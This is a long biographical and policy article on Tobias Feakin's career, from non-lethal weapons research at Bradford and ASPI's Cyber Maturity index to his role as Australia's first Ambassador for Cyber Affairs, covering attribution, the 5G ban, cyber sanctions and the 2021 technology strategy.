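# Tobias Feakin: career from RUSI and ASPI to Australia's first cyber ambassador

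## Training in Britain and research at RUSI and ASPI, to 2016

Tobias (Toby) Feakin is an English-born security researcher who became Australia's first Ambassador for Cyber Affairs. Before that he spent most of a decade at two defence and security think tanks, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra. ASPI describes itself as an independent, non-partisan institute that the Australian government set up and partly funds.

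Australia's cyber ambassador works within the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) and deals with many governments on cyberspace, whereas most ambassadors represent their country in one other country. According to *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs*, the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' media release on the appointment, the ambassador was to lead Australia's international work on cyber security, help countries in the region build up their own defences, and argue against state censorship of the internet. The ambassador would work alongside a special adviser to the Prime Minister who covered cyber security as a whole.

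Feakin's posts, in order:

- **1998:** BSc in Security Studies, University of Bradford
- **2001 to 2005:** research and doctoral work at Bradford on non-lethal weapons; PhD in 2005
- **2007 to 2012:** Director of National Security and Resilience, RUSI
- **2012 to 2016:** ASPI, where he founded the International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC) in 2013
- **2014 to 2016:** member of the expert panel for Australia's Cyber Security Review
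- **January 2017 to the end of 2022:** Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, a title that later took in critical technology
- **From 2023:** founder of the consulting firm Protostar Strategy

### Non-lethal weapons at Bradford

The University of Bradford, which awarded both degrees, gives their years in *Bradford Graduate, Dr Tobias Feakin, appointed as Australia's inaugural Ambassador*. Feakin's doctorate was in International Politics and Security Studies. In a 2024 podcast interview, the McCrary Institute's *Cybersecurity Diplomacy and Technological Leadership with Australia's Toby Feakin*, he said it was about non-lethal technologies, including electromagnetic pulse and acoustic devices.

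Non-lethal weapons are meant to incapacitate people or disable equipment while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and damage to the surroundings. Feakin's Bradford colleagues Lewer and Davison (2005) sorted them in *Non-lethal technologies* by how they work: kinetic energy, barriers and entanglements, electricity, sound, directed energy and chemicals. Rubber bullets, nets, Tasers and tear gas were already in use.

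Feakin first studied non-lethal weapons as an undergraduate, writing a 1998 dissertation on their use in British policing. By 2001 he was writing for the Bradford Non-Lethal Weapons Research Project, in the university's Department of Peace Studies. He was still its research associate in May 2005, according to the staff list in *Bradford Non-Lethal Weapons Research Project (BNLWRP)* (2005). His views at the time are clearest in a report he wrote alone, *Bradford Non-Lethal Weapons Research Project (BNLWRP). Research Report 3* (Feakin, 2001).

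Much of that report surveys new devices, but it ends with an argument about the British police. Its main example is from Bradford, the university's home city, where rioters fought the police for almost 11 hours in July 2001 and injured around 120 officers. The police had shields, batons and body armour. Their next step up was plastic bullets, which no force had ever fired on the British mainland; the chief constable kept them on standby but decided against using them. Feakin put these options on a scale he called a "force continuum", with body armour at one end and live ammunition at the other. He thought the police needed something to fill the wide gap in the middle.

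He cautiously made the same case using two police shootings from that month. Officers in Liverpool had killed Andrew Kernan, a man with schizophrenia who was carrying a samurai sword, and Feakin thought a Taser could have disabled him. Officers in London had shot Derek Bennett, who was holding a hostage with a cigarette lighter shaped like a pistol. Feakin conceded that the officers could hardly have known it was a lighter, and that such a case might require lethal force.

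He also set the conditions that only specially trained units should carry Tasers and that the police should get thorough human rights training, since the conduct of the Italian police at the Genoa summit that summer had shown how police could abuse crowd-control equipment. He doubted claims made by manufacturers and the military. The US military was testing a vehicle-mounted microwave beam that heats the skin at up to 700 yards. It had reported one injury in more than 6,500 tests on 72 people, and a colonel in charge called the weapon absolutely safe. Feakin considered the claim that it did no long-term harm unsubstantiated, and asked what would happen if somebody turned the power up.

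Although none of this is about computers, Feakin told the McCrary Institute that he had spent his whole career, "PhD included", on new and emerging technologies.

### RUSI, 2007 to 2012

The public record is thinnest on Feakin's years at RUSI. His title and dates there come from *Tobias Feakin*, a biography on the website of Aspen Digital, a programme to which he contributes. RUSI's own profile, *Dr Tobias Feakin*, names him as a current Senior Associate Fellow but mentions his earlier time there only in a list of research and advisory positions, without a title or dates.

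"Resilience" was an official term in Britain in those years for the ability of government, emergency services and essential industries to withstand and recover from a serious disruption, such as a terrorist attack, flood or pandemic. A post covering both national security and resilience therefore dealt with much more than cyber attacks. Feakin's first work in Australia was also broader than cyber security. According to Aspen Digital, he oversaw counter-terrorism, critical infrastructure protection, border security and policing at ASPI.

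### ASPI and the International Cyber Policy Centre

Official biographies list Feakin as ASPI's Director of National Security Programs from 2012. ASPI bylines from 2013 and 2014 list him as a senior analyst and, from August 2013, director of the ICPC. He may well have taken on the national security title later, with the biographies applying it to his whole time at ASPI.

ASPI had been publishing on cyber security for several years before Feakin arrived. *ASPI's decades*, the institute's own account in The Strategist, traces this work back to a paper by Alastair MacGibbon, who argued that policy had fallen behind both the public's use of technology and its abuse by criminals and foreign powers. MacGibbon was the Prime Minister's special adviser on cyber security by the time Feakin became ambassador. In 2011 Australia and the United States agreed to consult each other if a cyber attack threatened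 the security of either.

ASPI thought Australia lacked a forum for discussing cyber policy. Feakin and Peter Jennings, the institute's head, wrote that the country had two separate debates on the subject, one inside government and often highly classified, the other among people with deep technical knowledge. They wanted a broader debate that included companies, because the private sector and civil society run most of the internet, and rules of behaviour drawn up without them would not last.

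The date of the founding is secure. Feakin announced the centre on ASPI's blog on 1 August 2013, in The Strategist's *Launching the ASPI International Cyber Policy Centre* (2013), with four aims:

- to raise public understanding of cyber security in Australia and the Asia-Pacific
- to give policy advice
- to host "Track 1.5" and "Track 2" dialogues, meaning unofficial talks between countries, with officials taking part in the first kind and only outsiders in the second
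- to keep government, business and the public talking to each other

He described the centre as bringing together government departments and private-sector partners. The only company he named was the Commonwealth Bank, which held the launch forum with ASPI the next day. The speakers included David Irvine of ASIO, the domestic security service, and Malcolm Turnbull, then a member of parliament. In January 2016 Turnbull, by then Prime Minister, announced a US–Australia Cyber Security Dialogue, which ASPI would convene with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Feakin co-chaired the first meeting.

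### The Cyber Maturity index

The centre's best-known product under Feakin was an annual ranking of countries. Feakin, Woodall and Aiken published the first edition, *Cyber Maturity in the Asia-Pacific Region (2014)*, in April 2014. It assessed 14 countries in the region and added the United States and the United Kingdom as benchmarks. They used "maturity" to mean that a country has laws, policies and organisations for dealing with cyberspace, and that these work. They explained in The Strategist's *Cyber maturity in the Asia-Pacific region* that a catalogue of hardware and capabilities would have given only a thin description.

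The first edition had nine indicators under four topics: governance, military use, the digital economy and business, and social engagement. The second added financial cybercrime as a topic of its own. The fullest description of the scoring is in a guide to such tools for the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international body that coordinates cyber aid. There Weisser Harris, Wallace and colleagues, in *Global Overview of existing national cyber capacity Assessment Tools (GOAT)*, set out the method of the 2017 edition, which by then had ten indicators:

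1. Experts from government agencies and the private sector rate the importance of each indicator from 1 to 10. The average of their ratings is that indicator's weight, $w$.
2. ASPI's analysts give each country a score, $s$, from 0 to 10 on each indicator.
3. They multiply each score by its weight, add up the results, and express the sum as a percentage of the highest sum possible:

$$\text{total} = 100 \times \frac{\sum w_i s_i}{\sum 10\,w_i}$$

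The weights strongly affect a country's score. Suppose there were only two indicators, government structure with a weight of 8 and public awareness with a weight of 4. A country scoring 9 on the first and 3 on the second would get 84 out of a possible 120, or 70%. If the experts had swapped the two weights, the same country would get 50%.

The table shows the leading countries in the first two editions. The 2014 figures come from *Australia needs effective government cyber policy leadership* (Computerworld, 2014), and the 2015 figures come from *Australia falls to fifth place in ASPI privacy rankings* (Bushell-Embling, 2015).

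| Country | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 86.3 (1st) | 90.7 (1st) |
| United Kingdom | 81.2 (2nd) | not included |
| Australia | 75.8 (3rd) | 79.9 (5th) |
| Japan | below Australia | 85.1 (2nd) |
| South Korea | below Australia | 82.8 (3rd) |
| Singapore | below Australia | 81.8 (4th) |

The country profiles are more informative than the totals. In 2014 China did well on international engagement and the role of its military, but badly on public awareness and the gap in internet access between cities and the countryside. Singapore did well on nearly every measure, but its laws came close to censorship. Myanmar had hardly any infrastructure. Feakin noted in *What Does the Cyberspace Landscape Look Like in the Asia-Pacific?*, a summary for his former employer RUSI, that only 1.1% of Myanmar's people were online, compared with 84.1% in South Korea.

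The paper was blunt about Australia, even though the institute received government money. The Abbott government had abolished the post of National Security Adviser in October 2013, and the paper said nobody could be sure who now led cyber policy. It called for an updated strategy and said most of the government's contact with business seemed to run one way. An exception was the iCode, a voluntary scheme under which internet providers warn customers whose computers are infected.

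The second edition appeared in October 2015. ASPI reported in The Strategist's *Cyber maturity in the Asia–Pacific 2015* (2015) that Australia had dropped from third to fifth despite a better score, because other countries had improved faster. The real fall was three places, because the UK was no longer ranked and Australia would have moved up to second if three countries had not overtaken it. Japan's total must have risen by more than nine points in eighteen months. Some of that probably reflects real reform, since Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all created new bodies or given cyber policy more weight in government. But the new financial cybercrime category also changed what the total measured, so scores from the two years are not strictly comparable.

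Small gaps between countries' scores mean very little. Two analysts could score the same indicator one mark apart, and because the ten indicators are weighted equally, that would change a country's total by one point, the gap between South Korea and Singapore in 2015.

A deeper limitation of ASPI's index is its reliance on public sources, which make it easy to find a published strategy or a new agency but much harder to tell whether either works. Military capabilities are also largely secret. Feakin acknowledged part of this problem when he wrote of "impressive-looking policy documents" in India, Japan and Singapore and warned that carrying them out would not be easy. *Cybersecurity Index of Indices* (2015), by the technology consultancy ABI Research, praised the country profiles but said the index needed a survey to supplement its open sources. At least by 2017, ASPI was inviting embassies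 to check the facts in their countries' profiles, but it did not let any government decide the conclusions.

The index therefore showed reasonably well which countries had built institutions for cyber policy, but it was a poor guide to which could withstand an attack. Diplomats and aid agencies could use it to see where a neighbour was weak and offer help. The 2015 edition added a separate "cyber engagement scale" for this purpose.

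In 2015, SBS's *Australia falling behind in cyber-attack protection, report says* quoted Feakin as expecting China to challenge the United States for first place in ASPI's Cyber Maturity rankings by 2020. The series ended too early to test this forecast. Feakin co-wrote the third edition, *Cyber Maturity in the Asia-Pacific region (2016)*, with Nevill, Hawkins and colleagues. It covered 23 countries. After he left, *Cyber Maturity in the Asia-Pacific Region (2017)*, by Hanson, Uren and colleagues, covered 25. ASPI then stopped publishing the series while it looked for new funding and reconsidered its research.

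### The Cyber Security Review and the 2016 strategy

Seven months after the first index called for a new strategy, the government began work on one. Prime Minister Tony Abbott (2014), in *Cyber Security Review*, announced on 27 November that his department would lead a six-month review with help from a panel of experts. He said the review was meant to have government and industry work together against attacks on Australian networks. The timing does not show that ASPI's criticism prompted the review.

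The panel was small and drew mostly on business. A 2015 release in the government archive PM Transcripts gives its membership:

- Jennifer Westacott, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia
- John Stewart, chief security and trust officer at Cisco, the American maker of network equipment
- Mike Burgess, chief information security officer at Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company
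- Sir Iain Lobban, former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who joined after the others
- Tobias Feakin, director of the ICPC

Feakin was the only member from a think tank. By the time Lobban joined, the review team had spoken to more than 140 organisations in Australia and abroad.

Within two weeks of the review's announcement, Feakin's staff had publicly warned against a "cautious audit of existing structures" and asked for an "outward-facing cyber strategy", as a colleague reported in The Strategist's *Cyber review* (2014). This was well short of proposing an ambassador, but it had a similar international focus, in keeping with the centre's founding interest in international rules and regional dialogue.

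The Turnbull government released the strategy, which came with A$230 million in funding, in April 2016. It committed Australia to working with international partners for an open and free internet. Computerworld's *Government appoints cyber ambassador* traces the new post to that document, and ministers later called the ambassador one of the strategy's principal initiatives. The public record does not show which panel member or official first suggested the post.

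Feakin therefore took a job created by a strategy he had helped to prepare. Ministers listed his seat on the panel among his qualifications when they announced the appointment that November. iTnews' *Meet Australia's first 'cyber ambassador'* called him "one of the key architects" of the strategy and did not criticise the choice. In the McCrary Institute interview, Feakin said he got the job because of his earlier work on cyber and technology, including setting up the centre at ASPI.

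## Work as Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, 2016 to 2019

Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, announced Feakin's appointment on 10 November 2016. He was to lead Australia's international cyber work with MacGibbon, help the region with its cyber security and oppose internet censorship. She expected him to start in January 2017, so the 2016 start date given in some accounts refers to the announcement.

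iTnews reported that Feakin would answer to Bishop and DFAT's senior diplomats and would work with Dan Tehan, the minister assisting the Prime Minister on cyber security. Feakin told the McCrary Institute that the office was at first "me and kind of one other person". Frances Adamson, the head of DFAT, told him to get on with it and promised her support. As he remembered it, the government had to deliver an ambassador, which it now had, and an international strategy.

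### The International Cyber Engagement Strategy

Bishop launched the strategy on 4 October 2017 at Telstra's cyber security centre. According to her speech, the Australian Government's *Launch of Australia's International Cyber Engagement Strategy* (2017), it covered digital trade, cybercrime, international security, international cooperation, human rights and sustainable development. Its overall aim was a "free, open and secure" internet. Australia had already said that it could carry out cyber attacks, and the strategy explained in more detail how the government authorises them. Bishop said for the record that Australia's use of such attacks had to comply with the law.

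Feakin wrote some "top lines" for the strategy and asked other departments to fill in the rest. His pitch was "Get your agenda into this document", and he argued that this would make their existing international work more visible. Asking for contributions this way was a good way to win support, but it also tends to produce a document with something for everybody. Bishop called the strategy's mandate "broad and ambitious".

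He also chaired a regular meeting of all the departments interested in cyber issues. About 10 people came to the first ones, mostly from national security. By the end of his term more than 50 wanted to attend, and there was not space for them all. He gave British MPs a similar account in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy* (2021), but called attendance an "unscientific" measure. The growth does show that officials outside the security agencies had come to see cyber policy as their business. Feakin thought this mattered because a government that considers only national security can easily miss the economic cost of a decision. By 2021 the group was also choosing priority countries and writing an action plan for each.

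The office had no branches abroad. Instead, it gathered diplomats at a few embassies and trained them to raise and report on cyber issues without being specialists.

There is less evidence of work against censorship than of work on Bishop's other original tasks. In her speech, she mentioned Australian support for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and for the Digital Defenders Partnership, which helps activists under digital attack. She spoke much more about security, aid and rules for states.

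### UN norms and public attribution

The rules in question came from the United Nations, and the main ones were older than Feakin's post. In 2013 Australia chaired a UN group of government experts, which agreed that existing international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 the experts added 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. Feakin gave the British MPs three examples:

- states should leave each other's critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, alone in peacetime
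- they should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents
- they should deal with malicious traffic coming from their own territory

The norms are voluntary, and a state that ignores them faces no automatic penalty. UN members reaffirmed them in 2021 and worked out practical steps for following them. Feakin considered this progress fast by the standards of international law, but told the MPs that some states were violating the norms and that others needed more confidence in responding. Bishop had likewise said in 2017 that there must be consequences for those who break the rules.

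Public attribution was the easiest consequence to impose. Security agencies first trace an intrusion to a group, and perhaps to the government behind it, using evidence such as the attackers' software and servers. Before ministers decide whether to make the finding public, often together with other countries, someone has to work out what can safely be released. Feakin described receiving classified reports, some from allies, and "scratching your head" over how to remove the secret parts and leave something that companies could act on.

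Officials were nervous about naming anyone, especially China, because Australia depended on it economically and governments prefer to handle such matters quietly. Feakin said Japan and South Korea were just as wary when he first raised the idea with them.

Feakin singled out Cloud Hopper, a campaign against managed service providers, which run computer systems for many other businesses. An attacker who gets into one provider may be able to reach its customers too. On 21 December 2018, ministers blamed the campaign on a group known as APT10, which they said was acting for China's Ministry of State Security. Feakin told the McCrary Institute that Australia had never before publicly made such an accusation against China.

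The Australian Government's official statement, *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018), supports most of this. Ministers named China and the ministry, but they did not use the name Cloud Hopper or describe the announcement as a first, so those details are Feakin's. They cited a 2015 promise by the G20 countries not to steal commercial secrets through hacking, rather than the UN norms. China and Australia had repeated that promise to each other in 2017, which made the accusation harder to dismiss.

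Naming China did the government little political harm at home. The Labor opposition backed the principle the same day, in the Australian Labor Party's *Attribution of Chinese Cyber-Enabled Commercial Intellectual Property Theft* (2018). Feakin had argued inside government for more openness, and he later helped explain the decision. In the Australian Government's *The Lowy Institute International Cyber Engagement Q and A*, the host asked him how Australia decides whom to name.

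Being named in 2018 did not stop the Ministry of State Security. In the Australian Government's 2021 statement *Australia joins international partners in attribution of malicious cyber activity to China*, ministers blamed the ministry for exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, and affecting thousands of computers worldwide. They were also concerned by reports that it was paying contract hackers to steal intellectual property, the same kind of theft they had complained about in 2018. The ministry might have done even more if nobody had named it, but these two cases are not enough to tell.

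Feakin's main argument for attribution was a stronger one: companies own most of the systems under attack, and they cannot defend themselves against a threat that the government keeps secret. The 2018 statement came with practical advice for managed service providers and their customers. He also thought that each attribution made the next one easier. In 2024 Australia led an attribution against another Chinese group, APT40, and this time Japan and South Korea joined.

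### The 5G decision

Feakin called the government's approach in these years "security first". He thought Australia had let its economic interests in China outweigh security for too long, and he described the decision on 5G mobile networks as the "hammer blow" in correcting this.

Scott Morrison, the Treasurer and acting Minister for Home Affairs, and Mitch Fifield, the communications minister, announced it on 23 August 2018. Their reasoning, in the Australian Government's *Government provides 5G security guidance to Australian carriers* (2018), was mostly about how the networks work:

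1. Older mobile networks have a core, which handles sensitive functions such as access control, call routing and billing, and an edge, which consists of the radios and other equipment that connect phones to the core.
2. An operator can therefore keep a supplier it does not fully trust at the edge and protect the core.
3. In 5G the sensitive functions gradually move towards the edge, until the distinction disappears.
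4. Somebody who controls equipment at the edge could then get around the usual protections.

The government said it had found "no combination of technical security controls that sufficiently mitigate the risks". It told operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used certain vendors. These were vendors that might well receive "extrajudicial directions", or orders without court approval, from a foreign government to act against Australian law. The duty came from telecommunications security reforms due to take effect on 18 September, which also let the government intervene and issue directions to operators.

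This guidance on an existing law named no company or country, but in practice it banned two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE. Huawei said the government had told it that neither company could supply 5G equipment in Australia, according to CIO's *Huawei, ZTE banned from Australian 5G rollouts*.

Ministers made the decision to ban Huawei from Australia's 5G network, and their announcement does not mention the cyber ambassador. iTnews' *Turnbull defends Australia front running Huawei 5G ban* reports that Malcolm Turnbull, who was Prime Minister at the time of the ban, later defended it as his government's decision. It was then still uncertain whether Britain and Germany would also ban Huawei. Feakin called the ban the first decision of its kind in the world, but in the McCrary interview he claimed no personal part in it.

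Feakin discussed Australia's 5G policy abroad. In November 2019 he sat on a panel on 5G, security and trade at a UN forum in Berlin, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Tech nationalism* (2019). The session's title hints at the objection that governments use security as an excuse to shut out foreign competitors. Australia's test for vendors is open to this objection because it depends on the laws of the vendor's home country. Ministers did not accuse anybody of spying, and a Chinese company could not pass the test simply by behaving well.

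Feakin's answer, at least in 2024, was that a government has to ask where the equipment, the money and the people come from. He had no objection to a foreign supplier that could show how it used data and who had access to it, but said that kind of transparency "doesn't exist right now". This standard is reasonable, but openness about data probably would not have met the 2018 concern, however complete it was, because that concern was about what a foreign government might order a company to do later.

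The government did at least explain its position on 5G. *Australia and the great Huawei debate* (2019), published on ASPI's blog The Strategist, contrasted the government's clear messaging with President Trump's confused statements about Huawei. ASPI was Feakin's former employer and not neutral, but the government's 2018 announcement does set out an argument that an engineer could check.

### Capacity building

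Many of Australia's neighbours still had to choose their own 5G suppliers, and Feakin told the British MPs that some of Australia's aid went on helping them assess the risks. Most of the early projects were more basic. DFAT called for bids for grants of up to A$100,000 in January 2017, the month Feakin started, according to iTnews. Bishop's speech that October described several larger ones:

- a network through which Pacific countries could share information about cyber attacks, which 11 countries already supported
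- scholarships for a cyber security diploma at the University of the South Pacific
- work with Pacific police, prosecutors and judges on cybercrime
- translations of the "Essential Eight", the Australian Signals Directorate's basic security measures, into the 10 official languages of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN

Companies also took part. The airline Qantas supported a project on the security of regional aviation, and Australian banks helped make their customers around the region more aware of the risks. Later projects included a cyber security operations centre in Papua New Guinea.

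Feakin presented the growth of this programme as one of his main achievements. His figures vary with the occasion:

| Source | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop's speech, October 2017 | $4 million over four years | a further $10 million |
| Feakin to British MPs, September 2021 | $4 million over four years | just under $100 million over a similar period |
| Feakin's statement on leaving | not given | $100 million invested |
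| Feakin to the McCrary Institute, 2024 | $1 million | well over $100 million |

The two starting figures are compatible, because $4 million over four years is $1 million a year. But the 2024 version seems to compare one year's money with the total for his whole term, which makes the programme appear to have grown a hundredfold. The comparison he gave the MPs is fairer and implies growth of about 25 times, which is still a very large increase for a small office.

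Bishop's speech confirms the original $4 million and the first increase. The figures near $100 million all come from Feakin, and they mix money the government was investing with money it had "spent". He did not say whether they include the Coral Sea cable, an undersea internet link to the Pacific islands that he mentioned separately.

When he left, Feakin said Australia was delivering more than 100 projects with "positive economic and security outcomes", as quoted in iTnews' *Australia's first cyber ambassador moves on*. Neither the money nor the number of projects shows whether the countries became harder to attack. In 2024, Feakin thought Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had improved quickly, partly by copying the American and Australian cyber security agencies, but he still called the Pacific islands, where many of the early projects had gone, a "weak spot". Faster connections were exposing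 the islands to new threats before they could build defences.

His most convincing argument was that nothing was more powerful than a country being able to see for itself what is happening on its own networks. A government that can do this does not need to take Australia's word about who is attacking it, and may be more willing to name the attacker publicly.

### Cyber sanctions

Feakin called sanctions a "labor of love". He said he had argued for them from the day he arrived and spent six years working toward them, but left before Australia used them.

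Australia's Parliament passed the law, the *Autonomous Sanctions Amendment (Magnitsky-style and Other Thematic Sanctions) Act 2021*, on 2 December 2021, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia*, and it took effect on 8 December. The regulations implementing it followed on 21 December. Feakin had by then been in office for almost five years, so his "six years" must refer to his whole term.

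"Magnitsky-style" laws are named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who died in custody after exposing official fraud. They let a government freeze the assets of particular people and ban them from travelling to the country. The 2021 Act allows Australia to base sanctions on a type of conduct, including malicious cyber activity, as well as on a country, so ministers can sanction a hacker without sanctioning the state where the hacker lives.

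DFAT's official history of the law, *Autonomous Sanctions Amendment (Magnitsky-style and Other Thematic Sanctions) Act 2021*, does not mention Feakin. It describes the reforms as part of the response to a parliamentary inquiry into sanctions for human rights abuses, which reported in December 2020. This does not contradict his account, because an official who lobbies colleagues leaves few public traces, and someone had to make sure that a law that began with human rights also covered cyber attacks. But it suggests that the inquiry created the opportunity for the reforms, and it is hard to judge how much Feakin contributed.

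The first target was Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian whom Australia sanctioned on 23 January 2024 for his role in the 2022 attack on the health insurer Medibank Private. The attackers stole 9.7 million records, including sensitive medical information, and put some of them on the dark web. Under the sanctions, anyone who gives Ermakov assets, including a ransom payment, risks up to 10 years in prison, according to the Australian Government's *Cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyber attack* (2024). Britain and the United States sanctioned him on the same day.

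Feakin had been out of office for just over a year. He said he felt proud but kept it to himself, and that not having used the sanctions was almost his biggest regret. The delay is not very surprising, because sanctions of this kind need a named target, and ministers said their agencies had worked for 18 months to link Ermakov to the attack.

Australia has used the power several times since:

- **May 2024:** a Russian citizen, over ransomware. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Australia's second ever cyber sanction imposed* (2024) came with advice on defending against the LockBit group.
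- **Later in 2024:** three Russians involved in Evil Corp, a long-running cybercrime group, in the Australian Government's *Cyber sanctions imposed on Russian citizens for cybercrime*.
- **February 2025:** ZServers, a company, and five people, again over Medibank, in the Australian Government's *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack*.
- **November 2025:** Media Land and ML.Cloud, two Russian companies that provide services to cybercriminals, and two of their staff, in the Australian Government's *Sanctions Imposed on Russian Cybercrime Service Providers for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2025).

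The Australian Government (2025) told Parliament that its purpose in the February 2025 case was to "impose costs on, influence, and deter" the people responsible. Feakin was less confident that deterrence had worked in his time. At the end of the McCrary interview he mentioned, unprompted, all the work on deterrence that "never quite seemingly got there".

There is good reason to doubt that sanctions have much effect, since a criminal in Russia probably has no savings in Australia and no plans to travel there. But the ban on payments may cut off some ransom money, and exposure ruins a hacker's anonymity. The move from individual hackers to their suppliers also looks sensible, because a hosting company needs customers and banks in a way that a lone hacker does not.

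Australian authorities handled 1,524 cyber incidents in 2025-26, up 21.6% on the year before, but those aimed at national security or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). These latest official figures do little to show whether sanctions work, because sanctions are only one of many possible influences on them. Richard Marles, the defence minister, called AI the "defining force" of the year because it lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster.

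All five rounds of sanctions targeted criminals and the companies that serve them, whereas the UN norms apply to states. Feakin's own example of state behaviour, Volt Typhoon, is discouraging. The United States had revealed that this Chinese operation was placing hidden access in critical infrastructure for possible use in a war, which Feakin took as a sign of how "adventurous" China had become. Critical infrastructure is the first thing the norms are supposed to protect, but it is unclear how they apply to an intruder who has not yet damaged anything. Feakin said governments still had a tremendous amount of work to do on this.

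## The wider role covering critical technology, and the end of the term

Feakin had joined DFAT to work on cyberspace, but the argument over 5G was about which company makes a technology and which government can give that company orders. The government eventually widened his role to include these questions, and he became Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology.

### The new title

The exact date of the change is unclear. Feakin told British MPs that it happened in late 2019 (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021), while Information Age's *Australia appoints new cyber affairs ambassador* puts it in early 2020. DFAT's *Annual Report* for the year to June 2020, the nearest thing to an official record, gives no month and so fits both dates. In April 2020 DFAT invited public ideas for a strategy on cyber and critical technology, but Jenkins's report on this, *Submissions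 open for DFAT's next strategy on international cyber and technology policy* (2020), still used Feakin's old title.

The government issued media releases for Feakin's original appointment and for both permanent successors, but it seems to have widened the job without one. Based on the dates, I think the government made the decision in late 2019 and the new title caught on over the following months.

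DFAT described the change in its annual report as part of an "enhanced approach" to Australia's national security interests in critical technology. In the call for submissions it gave a different reason, that its interests in cyberspace and in technology increasingly depended on each other. Feakin's biography for the National Security Podcast episode *Australia's Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology on a values-based approach* cites technology's central role in geopolitics. The annual report's reason concerns only security, and Feakin later warned the British MPs against viewing technology only in those terms.

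### The 2021 strategy

DFAT had planned to finish the new strategy in 2020, but Marise Payne, then foreign minister, launched it on 21 April 2021. It is still labelled the 2020 strategy in one of its annexes. The Business Council of Australia hosted the launch, and Telstra again provided the venue. The council's chief executive, Jennifer Westacott, had sat with Feakin on the Cyber Security Review panel.

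In DFAT's *International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021), critical technologies are current and emerging technologies that can "significantly enhance, or pose risks to" Australia's prosperity, society and national security. DFAT gave six examples and said there were others:

- cyberspace itself
- artificial intelligence
- 5G
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices connected to the internet
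- quantum computing
- synthetic biology, the engineering of living things

This definition covers almost everything, since any widely used technology can help or harm a country, so it is of little use to an ambassador deciding what to work on. Feakin told the MPs that his portfolio had "expanded enormously" and that he could "drink from multiple fire hoses" if he chose to. He said that constantly balancing priorities was one of the challenges of the job.

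The strategy has 15 chapters under three "pillars", plus an opening part on diplomacy, and lists 37 actions:

| Part | Goal | Chapters | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Australia is a trusted and influential leader | opening part | 3 |
| Values | technology upholds liberal democratic values | democratic principles; human rights; ethics; diversity and gender equality | 11 |
| Security | technology is secure, resilient and trusted | peace and stability; disinformation; cyber security; cybercrime; online harms | 12 |
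| Prosperity | technology supports sustainable growth | regional connectivity; markets and supply chains; research and industry; standards; internet governance; digital trade | 11 |

The action plan names the agencies responsible for each action, but it sets no deadlines, budgets or measures of success. Many of the actions begin with words like "promoting", "supporting" or "engaging", so it would be hard to tell whether anybody had completed them. Feakin defended the strategy as a top-level statement of what Australia wanted, which any diplomat could use to ask sensible questions about technology. It probably works well enough for that, but it is much less useful for checking what the government achieved.

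Feakin led the drafting during 2020 and signed an introduction. DFAT met more than 100 experts from over 70 organisations. But other departments contributed, Payne wrote the foreword, and the result was government policy, so it is poor evidence of Feakin's personal views.

### What the strategy commits Australia to on AI

None of the 37 actions mentions AI by name, but it appears as an example in several chapters, mostly those on human rights, ethics, and peace and stability.

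DFAT expected AI to add trillions of dollars to the global economy and to improve medical diagnosis. It thought well-designed systems could reduce discrimination by removing unconscious bias from decisions, but warned that developers can build bias in through algorithms and unrepresentative data. In the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Launch of the International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021), Payne said AI-powered surveillance could help the police if it had the right safeguards, but that governments had also used such systems against political dissidents.

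The commitments are modest:

- **Ethics:** Australia would take part in international talks on ethical principles and help develop non-binding frameworks. It was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and outside experts. At home it already had an AI Ethics Framework from November 2019, with eight voluntary principles, among them fairness, transparency and people's ability to contest a decision.
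- **Weapons:** Australia would support UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It welcomed those countries' agreement that the existing laws of war apply to such weapons. It did not propose a ban.
- **Aid:** Payne announced a partnership with the University of Technology Sydney to help Southeast Asian governments use AI ethically in public services.

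Payne also announced the first three grants from an A$12.7 million research programme with India. They went to projects on quantum ethics, company supply chains and the security of telecommunications networks.

DFAT generally preferred to apply existing international law to new technology and add voluntary norms where necessary. It suggested the UN's cyber norms as a possible model, and said that in keeping the peace it focused on how states use technology, "rather than regulating the technologies themselves". This approach is faster than negotiating a treaty, but rules copied from the cyber norms would be just as hard to enforce. They would also be poorly suited to dealing with biased algorithms, because the norms apply to states and the people who choose the training data mostly work for companies. For companies, DFAT relied largely on non-binding ethical frameworks and the UN's guiding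 principles on business and human rights.

### Feakin's evidence to the British MPs

Feakin appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee on 7 September 2021 with Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, Denmark's tech ambassador. He was a serving official and mostly defended Australian policy, but several of his judgements went further than the strategy.

His broadest claim was that power will "gravitate" towards the countries at the forefront of technologies such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, because these will shape economies, security and society over the coming century. In his introduction to the strategy, he had written instead that the advantage would go to countries that could harness innovation and manage its risks. The difference matters a lot to Australia, which imports more technology than it exports and so can't expect much power if it goes only to the inventors. Feakin's case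 for having ambassadors like himself was that Australia has a better chance if power also goes to countries that use technology well, and that its diplomats can help by influencing the rules under which other countries adopt it.

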